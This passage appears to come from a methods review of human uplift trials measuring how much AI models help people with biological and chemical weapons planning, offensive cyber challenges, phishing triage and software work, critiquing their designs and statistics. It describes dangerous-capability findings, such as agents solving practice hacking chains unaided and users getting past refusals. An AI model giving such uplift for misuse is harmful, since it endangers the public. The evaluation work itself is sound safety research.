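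The ten participants alternated between working with models and without them, much as doctors do in a radiology reader study. But the order was fixed rather than random, and if working with a model helped participants on later questions without one, the study would understate how useful the models were.

The study assigned two people to most of the written questions, which implies about 390 answers in all. That is enough to measure quite precisely how these ten people performed, but it is much weaker evidence about novices in general, because ten other people might be better or worse at getting help from a model. Some participants had already worked on testing models or writing prompts, so they may have been better at this than most novices.

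The researchers randomly assigned the 47 programmers to work with or without models, but only about 15 people attempted each task. The largest gap was on one coding task, where those with models averaged 78% and those without averaged 17%. If each attempt either passed or failed, these scores match 7 successes in 9 attempts and 1 in 6, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. It is believable that models helped on this task, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

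### Did the novices outperform experts?

Novices using AI models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. They scored 28% to the experts' 22% on virology troubleshooting, and 41% to 31% on practical work with human pathogens. Experts scored higher on molecular biology, 33% to 25%.

The experts could not use AI or consult colleagues, and they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The comparison therefore shows that a novice with a model can outscore an expert who has less time and no model, but not that the novice has become as capable as an expert, or how an expert with the same model would do.

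The best model working alone often outscored novices using models. In molecular biology it scored 49%, about twice the novices' score, and on a broader set of practical biology questions it scored 61% to their 42%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, where novices using models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But the study used only 18 questions from that test, and stopped collecting answers early because some participants had found the questions online.

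Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, as one would expect on tests where the models usually outscore their users. Deferring would be harmful on tasks that the models get wrong. Participants also had trouble telling when they were right. When those with models reported complete confidence, they were correct about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for those without.

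The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, the measures that make models refuse dangerous requests. In its summary, Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the study, describes nearly 90% of these participants as "indicating no meaningful barriers". That wording is stronger than the original measure supports, because the measure counts people who never mentioned safeguards in their written comments.

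Question-answering tests are also becoming less useful. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models, which mostly scored below experts in early 2023, had approached perfect scores on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly, the test can no longer distinguish it from a better one. Scores on written plans have more room to improve.

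### Planning trials at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes planning trials in its system cards, which describe how it tested each new model. It argues that tests should involve real people and compare AI with the most accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven developers, lists a trial for Anthropic and none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. OpenAI published its GPT-4 study in 2024, so the comparison probably covers only later work.

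| Model and task | With the model | Internet only | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, plan (May 2025) | 8 to 10 people per group | 8 to 10 people | 2.53 times the control score with Opus 4, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, protocol (April 2026) | 12 people | 6 people | Average of 4.3 critical failures out of 18 with the model |
| Claude Mythos Preview, plan (April 2026) | 10 people | None described | No plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |
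| Claude Mythos 5, biology plan (June 2026) | 5 teams of three | None described | No plan free of critical gaps |
| Claude Mythos 5, chemistry plan (June 2026) | 7 people | 3 people | "Significant uplift", without scores |

In the 2025 trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Gupta and colleagues summarise the ratios but list no statistical test for them. With such small groups, a ratio has a wide margin of error. Suppose two groups of nine people write plans for a village fair and average 25 and 50 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group. The ratio is 2, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.1 to 3.6.

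The 2026 protocol trial used a more informative scoring system. PhD biologists had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, published procedure. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for ten people using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. The best protocol had two critical failures, so none would have worked as written.

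A protocol with fewer critical failures is not necessarily more likely to succeed. If nobody corrects the errors, a protocol with two critical failures will still fail, just like one with six. The reduction matters only if the user, or someone helping, can find and fix the remaining errors. The trial did not test whether they could.

The figures also vary a good deal for reasons unrelated to the model. In an earlier trial, people using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, one fewer than people using Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours, while the later groups had three. The difference of one failure could be due to the schedule, the participants or chance, and it is almost half as large as the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

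Anthropic reports that participants using Mythos Preview did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet. The text of the card does not state the control group's average number of critical failures, the statistical test used or how people were assigned. It reports that five protocols the model produced without a person averaged 4.0 critical failures. The biologists therefore added no detectable benefit to what the model could do alone.

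The card describes no control arm for the planning trial of Mythos Preview. External experts judged how far the model had "uplifted" each plan, so they had to guess what the writer would have produced without it. Their ratings are therefore expert opinions about uplift rather than measurements of it. The same is true of the moderate to high uplift that the five biology teams using Mythos 5 reported for themselves.

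The chemistry trial compared seven people who used the model with three controls. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" but gives no scores or statistical test, so "significant" may not mean statistically significant. Pairing each model user with each control gives 21 pairs, and a standard rank-based test could reach the usual two-sided cut-off only if the model user did better in at least 20 of them.

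Anthropic gives more weight to an exercise on a beneficial task, protecting a crop from disease. In June 2026, it reported on six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist outscored all three teams that had one. Anthropic suggests that access to Mythos 5 cancelled the specialists' advantage. But if all six teams were equally good, two teams without a specialist would take the top two places by chance one time in five. And because every team had the model, the exercise did not measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

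Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, with two specialist teams and three non-specialist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, although graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart. Together, the exercises suggest that non-specialists with a strong model can come close to specialists with the same model on this task, but the exercises involved only 11 teams in total.

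### Amazon's larger study

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger study of a model Amazon had not yet released. They report 527 participants, but the group sizes in their results add up to 531. Participants wrote plans in the chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear domain. Most had taken at least one relevant university course but had not completed a degree in the subject. The nuclear domain required no previous study.

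Each domain had three groups of 35 to 49 people. Two groups wrote plans with the internet alone, and one of them returned on a second day to revise its plans with the model. The third group used the model from the start.

This design separates two effects. Generative uplift is the gain from having the model when writing a plan from scratch. The researchers measured it by comparing the third group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two. Revisionist uplift is the gain from using the model to improve an existing plan, which they measured by comparing the first group's plans before and after revision. In at least one domain, the two effects were statistically significant but in opposite directions.

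In the revision comparison, some of any improvement may have come from extra time rather than from the model. People who revised with the model also had four more hours and a second look at their work, and no group revised without the model. The other comparison does not have this weakness.

The researchers set a rule for what counted as "material" uplift. At least one of the measures that experts graded had to pass two tests:

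- the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction;
- the gain was at least 10% of the measure's range, such as 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The same measure had to pass both tests in both comparisons, for writing and for revising.

Only the radiological domain met the rule. Biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. In the chemical domain, the model helped people revise the operational parts of their plans but produced no detectable gain in the scientific parts. The paper's discussion of the radiological result mentions significant gains only in plans written from scratch and does not name the measure that passed in both comparisons.

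Requiring a large and statistically clear gain prevents a trivial difference from counting as dangerous. But failing the rule does not show that the gain was small. If the model's true effect on a measure were exactly 10% of the range, the estimate would fall below 10% about half the time by chance, and the measure would fail. The other requirements make failure even more likely. "No material uplift" therefore means that the study did not confirm a gain of that size.

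Experts also found expert-quality instructions in 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological plans written with the model, but only the radiological domain met the rule for uplift. A good plan written with a model is not by itself evidence of uplift, because the writer might have produced an equally good one from other sources.

After the study, Amazon added training data aimed at the weaknesses found and updated its content filters. According to Gupta and colleagues, a retest with the same framework found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. They do not report the number of participants in the retest or their scores, and a small retest could find a model below the thresholds even if it had hardly changed.

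The paper calls the study a randomised controlled trial in a table but describes no randomisation procedure. It reports only that the researchers tried to give the three groups similar levels of experience with language models. The groups may still have differed in other ways, such as motivation. Until Amazon explains how it assigned participants to groups, the study is better described as a large controlled comparison.

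### What can a grade of an untested plan show?

At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan in Amazon's study, without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Averaging several grades reduces the effect of any one grader's mistakes. If graders' errors are independent,

variance of a plan's average grade = variance in plan quality + (variance of grading error ÷ number of graders).

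Suppose the village-fair plans differ in quality with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each grader's error also has a standard deviation of 2. The variance of a plan's grade is 4 + 4 = 8 with one grader and 4 + 1 = 5 when four graders' scores are averaged. The required number of participants is proportional to this variance, so using four graders instead of one reduces it by about 38%. Adding more graders could bring the reduction to at most 50%.

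Averaging does not remove errors that graders share. The two kinds of expert in Amazon's study also disagreed widely. On average, technical experts estimated a 2.6% chance that a biological plan would achieve its goal, while operational experts estimated 19.6%. The researchers compared the lower of the two estimates with a 4% threshold for concern, so the plans fell below it. The average of the two would have been well above it. Gupta and colleagues brought in another expert when two graders of the same plan disagreed sharply, but they do not report how often this happened or any measure of agreement.

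Anthropic's expert ratings vary too. Three chemists rated the help they had received from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0, no better than a textbook or a simple web search. They may have asked for different things, or some may have been more skilled at asking. Either way, the median of three ratings is weak evidence of how much the model would help anyone else.

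Experts may also overrate AI's help outside their speciality. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview concluded that it helped most on topics the user knew least about, but one warned that people are also least able to spot errors on those topics.

Comparing two arms is safer than relying on absolute ratings, because if graders are equally optimistic about every plan, their optimism cancels out when researchers subtract one average from the other. The comparison can still be biased if graders react to the way models write. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, answers from people with models were about 38 words longer and more often set out as numbered steps. A grader who does not know which arm an answer came from may still recognise this style, or mistake detail for quality. Amazon's staff removed direct references to the model from the plans, which makes model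 use harder to recognise but does not stop graders from mistaking detail for quality.

Amazon also told graders not to mark a plan down for using short notes if they were fairly sure the writer could have supplied the details with more time. This is fair to people working under a time limit, but it means graders had to judge what the writer knew as well as what the plan contained.

Experts' judgments of a plan are more reliable when they find a specific error that would stop it from working than when they find none. Such an error is good evidence that the plan would fail as written, although a determined person might find and correct it. A plan with no visible error can still fail. In Active Site's laboratory trial, only 12 of the 29 people with a workable cloning plan succeeded. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test the biological designs people produced with Mythos 5, so it does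 not know whether they would work.

Neither Anthropic nor Amazon reports checking whether graders' scores predict success on harmless tasks, where someone could carry out the plans. Without such a check, a higher average grade shows that AI helped people write plans that experts find more convincing, but not how much AI raised the plans' chance of success.

Expert grading may also be too slow to keep up with new models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's September card, warns that such evaluations may become impractical or outdated, and calls for new automated tests. Automated tests would be faster and easier to repeat, but they would not measure uplift.

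## Does AI help people carry out cyber tasks?

Computer security researchers can let participants attack a practice computer or network that has known weaknesses and is kept separate from real systems, so they can see whether an attack works without harming anyone. Experts who grade a biosecurity plan have to guess whether it would work, because nobody is allowed to try it.

Many studies use capture-the-flag challenges, in which a participant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Software can check the submitted text, so no expert has to judge the result. The work also divides into stages, such as surveying the system, finding a weakness and using it, so researchers can record how far each person got. They can also describe a task's difficulty by the experience a person would need to complete it. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*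 uses a scale that runs from apprentice tasks (less than a year of experience) to expert tasks (typically ten years or more).

Practice systems are easier to attack than real ones because participants know that there is a weakness to find, and usually nobody is defending the system.

An early trial found little sign of uplift. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that 62 Meta employees spent an hour on one challenge with a search engine, then an hour on another with both a search engine and Meta's Llama 3 model. The 31 novices completed 39 stages with the model and 32 without it, while the 31 experts completed 6% fewer with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Everyone worked without the model first, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the second hour's results.

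### The RAND trial

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a larger study with a separate control group. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people, some novices and others with a technical background, who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without it.

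Participants attempted three chains of tasks, each covering an attack on a practice system from start to finish. The tasks involved network operations, operating systems, and finding and using software weaknesses. Most estimates of uplift in completing whole chains were not statistically significant. Nearly everyone in both groups failed the harder chains, so those results provide little evidence about AI's effect.

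The easiest chain is more informative. AI access raised its completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that novices gain more, and a rough calculation supports their caution. If participants were split evenly across the two skill levels and two arms, each of the four groups had about 39 people. A difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 18-point gain is compatible with no effect and with a gain of almost 40 points. The margin of error for the 13-point difference between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain would be about 30 points.

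AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, a boost across all the tasks.

This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm, because AI may change who reaches the later stages. Suppose 100 people in each arm must import a bank statement into the household-budget spreadsheet and then repair the errors. Without AI, the 40 most skilled people manage the import, and 20 complete the repairs. With AI, the same 40 manage the import, and 24 complete the repairs. Another 30 less skilled people also manage the import, and 9 of them complete the repairs. Among people who reached the second stage, 47% succeed with AI (33 of 70) and 50% without it (20 of 40). AI therefore appears not to help with the repairs,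 even though it raised the success rate of the 40 most skilled people from 50% to 60%.

Counting all participants gives 33 successes against 20. This comparison is fair, but it does not show which stage the AI helped with. Researchers can find out by letting everyone attempt every stage from a fresh start, as the Los Alamos researchers proposed for laboratory work.

Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once. Of those, 40% (a fifth of the whole AI arm) needed three or more follow-up messages, which slowed them down. The trial therefore measured the effect of models with their safeguards on, whereas Wan and colleagues had used a version of Llama 3 without moderation.

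Refusals may also reduce uplift more for some people than for others. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people who had an AI assistant during a hacking contest. Just over half had little or no experience of using AI for security challenges, but their conversations contained 91% of the refusals.

### Faster, among those who finished

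Among participants in the RAND trial who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant. Even in a larger trial, this comparison could be misleading because AI may affect who finishes. The finishers in each arm may therefore differ in ways other than AI access, even though random assignment made the arms alike at the start.

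Suppose two AI systems are tested on the spreadsheet task, with 100 people in each group. Neither system makes anyone faster or slower.

| Group | Finish in 2 hours | Finish in 6 hours | Never finish | Average time among finishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 20 | 60 | 4 hours |
| First AI | 20 | 0 | 80 | 2 hours |
| Second AI | 20 | 40 | 40 | 4 hours 40 minutes |

The first AI gives bad advice that stops the 20 slower people from finishing. That is its only effect, yet its users appear to work twice as fast as people without AI. The second AI helps 20 more people finish, all of them slowly, so its users appear slower than people without AI.

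In the RAND trial, more novices finished the easiest chain with AI than without it. If the additional finishers were mostly slow, the figure of 2.2 understates how much time AI saved the others. But AI may have led some slow, persistent people to give up, which would inflate the figure. A fair comparison of speed would cover only people who would have finished both with and without AI, and nobody can identify them.

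A simple solution is to report the share of all participants who have finished by each point in time. After two hours, 20% of each group in the table have finished. After six hours, 40% have finished without AI, 20% with the first AI and 60% with the second. These figures show that the first system hurt performance and the second helped, and they do not suggest that either made anyone faster.

Wan and colleagues' trial used both approaches. Novices were on average 9 minutes 12 seconds faster per stage with Llama 3, but this figure covers only those who reached the same stages in both hours. The researchers also ran a survival analysis, which includes people who ran out of time and records that they had not finished by then. In that analysis, the difference between the two hours could easily have been due to chance (P = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts).

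Even that analysis did not remove all the bias. Each stage was timed from when a person finished the previous one, so people who never finished the first stage were missing from the later comparisons. Measuring time from the start of the task would have kept them in.

### From chatbots to agents

RAND soon tested newer AI on the same challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands on a computer. With the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the earlier trial had almost never solved the harder challenges, even with a chatbot and eight hours.

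The model was not the only thing that changed:

- The earlier participants had to carry out a chatbot's suggestions themselves, but Claude Code ran commands and read the results on its own.
- RAND recruited no new participants. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process stopped responding.
- At least one run did not start from scratch, because a model took advantage of progress that a different model had already made on the same system.

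The follow-up is therefore close to an AI-alone condition and does not measure uplift. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is a reasonable inference, since the agent needed so little guidance, but no novices took part. The follow-up therefore does not show how many novices would get the software working, notice when it had stalled and keep going. Novices might also meet refusals, as half of the chatbot users did.

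The contest that Tang and colleagues studied suggests how much an agent can add even when the model stays the same. Over 24 hours, university students and others attempted 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points in total. The 41 people in the study could consult Claude models through a chat assistant. The researchers also ran the same models in four agent systems on the same challenges. The best combination of model and agent system took about four hours of running time, cost about $95 and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams.

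This comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the researchers ran 12 combinations of model and agent system, allowed each up to three attempts per challenge, and then compared the best one with the human teams. The choice of agent system also mattered. With either of the two stronger models, a coding assistant (Claude Code) and a proprietary security assistant did much better than two systems built specially for such contests. The researchers link this to better long-range planning and the freedom to install and use any tools they needed. A study that names only the model therefore leaves out an important part of the treatment.

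The chat records help explain why the agents did well. Participants usually ran the commands the assistant suggested and pasted back the output, with a median gap of 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of its suggestions. Many were mostly relaying text between the model and the computer, more slowly than an agent would. Their skill still mattered when they described the problem. People with more experience of using AI succeeded in 62% of their task attempts, compared with 27% for those with less. This is a correlation, and the experienced users may also have known more about security.

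A chatbot's user has to carry out its advice and report what happened, whereas an agent does most of this itself. A person supervising an agent sets the goal, approves or stops its actions, and decides whether to trust its reports of success. This takes different skills than using a chatbot and can lead to different mistakes, such as interrupting an agent that was making progress or letting one repeat a failed approach.

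Using a model as a chatbot and using it as an agent are different treatments, even when the model is the same. Researchers cannot update the RAND trial's estimates by assuming that participants had a better chatbot, because many people would now use an agent. A new trial would need to record how often people intervened and whether that helped, and to measure their working time separately from the agent's running time. Researchers could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the agent by randomising both whether people get an older or a newer model and whether they use it as a chatbot or an agent.

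The models have also improved quickly. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that leading models can complete on their own with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would have more than tripled in the eight months between the chatbots of August 2025 and the agents of April 2026. Both the better models and the change to agents probably contributed to RAND's second result, but the follow-up cannot separate their effects.

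AI capabilities have continued to grow since then. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest practice network the AI Security Institute had built. The network simulated that of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (AFP, 2026).

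Contest results cannot replace a new trial with people, because teams choose whether to use AI. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams at one 2026 contest used AI agents, but some of the strongest teams were among those using them.

### Trials with defenders

Defenders use AI too, and Microsoft has run several randomised trials of its own security products. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) reported large gains in speed and accuracy on tasks such as summarising a security incident. Results from a developer's own trials call for some caution, as with the medical software that Garg and colleagues reviewed.

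A later Microsoft trial is more informative because it included cases in which the AI was wrong. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, studied security analysts who check emails that employees have reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. An AI agent had already judged each email as malicious or harmless. The trial randomly assigned 167 analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails:

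- The control group saw the emails in random order and had no help from the agent.
- A second group saw the emails that the agent had flagged first, but did not know that an AI had sorted them.
- A third group saw the same order along with the agent's verdicts and its reasons.

Comparing the second and third groups separates the benefit of a better-ordered queue from the benefit of the advice. Few uplift studies make this distinction.

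Bono reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. This figure comes from a calculation in which analysts review only the emails the agent flagged, although in the trial they reviewed all 25. More than three-quarters of the gain came from the shorter queue. The calculation also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, which was true of the 93 emails in the trial's original collection. In Microsoft's larger samples, about 80% of the emails the agent flagged were malicious, and it caught about 80% of all malicious emails. At that accuracy, the gain falls to 5 times, or to about 3 times if 20% of the emails are malicious instead of 12%.

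The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two mistakes in each analyst's queue: a malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared and a harmless one that it had supposedly flagged. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the wrongly cleared threats, compared with 17% in the control group. They had been told that about 5% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were wrong, so this is another case in which a general warning did not protect people. But when the agent had correctly cleared an email, 86% of the analysts who saw its verdict judged the email correctly, compared with 65% of the control group.

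Judging by the trial's figures, companies would probably lose more by hiding the emails that the agent has cleared than Bono argues. Bono expects the loss to be small because analysts tend to agree with the agent anyway. Suppose the agent flags 80% of malicious emails. Analysts who saw its verdicts confirmed 88% of the threats it flagged, so they would catch about 70% of all threats. If they also reviewed the cleared emails, they would catch 54% of the threats the agent missed, which would raise the total to about 81%. Hiding the cleared emails would therefore let through about 11 more of every 100 malicious emails in this example, though it may still be worthwhile because it saves so much time.

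The control group caught 79% of threats, compared with 70% under the proposed system. Bono reports that the difference is not significant after adjusting for analysts' experience. But the adjusted estimate is a drop of 4 points (P = 0.497), which implies a 95% interval from a drop of about 15 points to a gain of about 8. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that the agent saves analysts' time, but does not establish that they would catch as many threats with it.

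## What should people with AI be compared with?

Every uplift figure depends on what the control group could use, so the same model could show a different uplift against a different control group. In RAND's cyber trial the control participants worked without AI, in Amazon's study they had the internet, and in the best-known trial of GPT-4 the control physicians had their usual reference sources.

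Suppose 60% of people repair the household-budget spreadsheet with a new chatbot. Researchers could set that one score against several others.

| Control arm | Control success | Uplift | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 20% | 40 points | What does the chatbot add to unaided ability? |
| Web search only | 35% | 25 points | What does it add to what people can find online? |
| Last year's chatbot | 50% | 10 points | What would releasing the new chatbot change? |

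All three uplifts are correct. The first is the largest but rarely the most useful, because few people have to work without the internet. The third matters most to a company deciding whether to release the new chatbot when the old one is already public. It also requires the largest trial. A trial needs about 20 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 40 points, and almost 400 per arm if the difference is 10.

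A human adviser is a more demanding comparison. If 65% of people succeed with a bookkeeper beside them, the new chatbot's uplift over the bookkeeper is −5 points. The chatbot could still worry someone concerned about misuse, since it can give thousands of people help that only a few could get from an expert. Comparing people using the chatbot with the chatbot working alone shows whether the people contribute anything.

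Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large cumulative change. If each year's chatbot raises the success rate by 10 points over the previous one, four yearly studies will each show a modest gain, while the total rise is 40 points. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this the "boiling frog" problem.

The control arm's score can itself be a useful result. METR notes that experts had disagreed about how much laboratory work novices could do without AI, and that the trial with 153 novices provided a baseline for judging later results.

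### What practitioners find difficult

Paskov and colleagues held their 16 interviews in July and August 2025. The interviewees discussed 16 studies. They did not expect to publish three of these because of security or commercial concerns, so the interviews include experience that is missing from the literature. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, and ten had worked on just one uplift study. The interviews show which problems researchers notice, but not how much those problems distort results.

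The paper rates each problem by how specific it is to language models. Only one problem, that the model can change during the study, gets the highest rating. Choosing a control, keeping AI out of the control, differences in skill at using AI, and participants' expectations all get the middle rating. Researchers in other fields know these problems, but their usual remedies work less well in studies of language models.

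Choosing a control is hard because a language model adds to the tools people already have. Programmers had automatic code completion before AI assistants, and people once called some of those older tools AI too. The interviewees want researchers to state which tool or way of working the AI replaces, and to agree on standard sets of control tools for common settings. These sets would make studies easier to compare, but they would need revising as ordinary software gained AI features.

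Participants' skill at using AI, which the paper calls AI literacy, affects how far a result generalises. One interviewee expected little uplift for someone who had never used a chatbot, and possibly much more for the same person six months later. Researchers can measure this skill when recruiting, randomise separately within each skill level, or train everyone first. Training makes participants more alike, but the study then estimates the effect on trained users.

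### Keeping AI out of the control arm

AI can help control participants even if they never use it themselves, as when someone copies a formula that a classmate got from a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues call this spillover. Like contamination, it usually makes the measured uplift too small. One interviewee expected more cheating than in a drug trial, because almost anyone can open a chatbot, whereas people in a drug trial's control arm probably cannot obtain the drug.

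The interviewees suggested blocking websites, lending out restricted laptops, monitoring what people use and keeping the study groups apart. They also suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

Published trials have combined these measures in different ways. Active Site added an exit survey to its block on chatbots and AI search summaries. In a trial of software developers, METR allowed search engines in the control condition, even though some use AI in the background, but it recorded participants' screens and found cheating in 3 of 54 recordings. At Los Alamos, Romero-Severson and colleagues recorded volunteers' interactions with one another as well as with the AI, which can reveal spillover.

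Blocking AI summaries in search results gives a cleaner control, and the study then measures what chatbots add to a web without AI. That control becomes less realistic as more search engines add summaries. Leaving them in lets a study measure what chatbots add to the web people actually use.

Removing participants who admit to cheating from the data, as some interviewees proposed, can create a new bias. If 35 of the 100 people in a control arm would succeed without cheating, and 60% of the treatment arm succeed, the true uplift is 25 percentage points.

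- If ten struggling people secretly use AI and five of them succeed as a result, the control rate rises to 40% and the measured uplift falls to 20 points. Removing the ten leaves 35 successes among 90 people, so the uplift is still only 21 points.
- If the ten cheats are able people who would have succeeded anyway, the uplift is correct until the researchers remove them. That leaves 25 successes among 90, and the uplift rises to 32 points.

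Researchers rarely know which kind of person cheated. They can keep everyone in the main analysis and report the results without the cheaters separately. Preventing cheating is better, but prizes for good performance, which encourage realistic effort, also give control participants a reason to cheat.

### A coin toss for every task

It has become hard to maintain a control condition without AI, for example in software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial with 16 developers who worked on large public software projects. They had contributed to their project for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

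METR randomised tasks instead of people. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, developers could use any AI tools or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

With this design, every developer works in both conditions, so differences in speed between developers do not distort the comparison. Nobody does the same task twice, so the design does not need the washout period that radiology studies use. Because developers listed their tasks before the coin toss, AI could not change what counted as a task. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, but those counts can rise just because AI writes longer code or people divide their work into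 smaller pieces.

The drawback is that tasks vary greatly in length, which adds noise. The researchers used the developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty. They estimated

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

so a negative result means that AI saved time.

Across 246 tasks, allowing AI made the work take 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%). The unadjusted difference was 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the forecasts. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

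Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code extremely well, the projects were large and complicated, and the AI was so unreliable that developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, and developers were too optimistic about when it would help. The researchers warn that this part of the analysis is speculative because they had too little data to test each explanation properly. The result applies to early-2025 tools used by people who needed unusually little help, and the researchers never claimed that AI slowed down programmers in general.

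### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, agents such as Claude Code had become popular. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers now refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

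In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Withholding a few tasks from a trial can hide all the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each with or without AI, and two that take 2 hours each with AI and 20 without it. Together, the ten tasks take 20 hours with AI and 56 without, a saving of 64%. If she withholds the two that take 20 hours without AI, the trial will find no saving. The coin toss still works, so the trial correctly estimates the effect on the tasks she submitted, but it leaves out the tasks on which AI saves the most time.

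Dropping a task after the coin toss is a bigger problem, because it biases the comparison even for the submitted tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the hardest tasks assigned to the control condition, the remaining ones are easier, and AI looks less helpful than it is.

Among the ten returning developers, AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4% (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) says these figures are probably a lower bound on the true benefit. It believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

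The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is probably not due to chance alone. If the two estimates were independent, chance would produce a shift that large only about 2% of the time. But the second figure covers only ten of the original 16 developers, and the pay and the choice of tasks had changed along with the tools.

METR's reading is plausible, but it assumes that developers correctly predicted which tasks AI would speed up. In the first trial, they were wrong about even the direction of the average effect. There may also be a bias the other way. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If regular use of AI has made developers slower at working without it, that loss inflates the trial's estimate of AI's benefit, much as a doctor's fading skill can inflate the measured value of a diagnostic tool.

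Agents also make time harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some struggled to report how long they had spent on each task.

### Replacing the control nobody wants

METR lists several ways to redesign the experiment. Shorter, better-paid sessions might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Giving everyone a fixed task would stop them from choosing favourable ones. Randomising developers instead of tasks would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks. However, more people might refuse to join if they risked losing AI for every task, and the estimate would be less precise.

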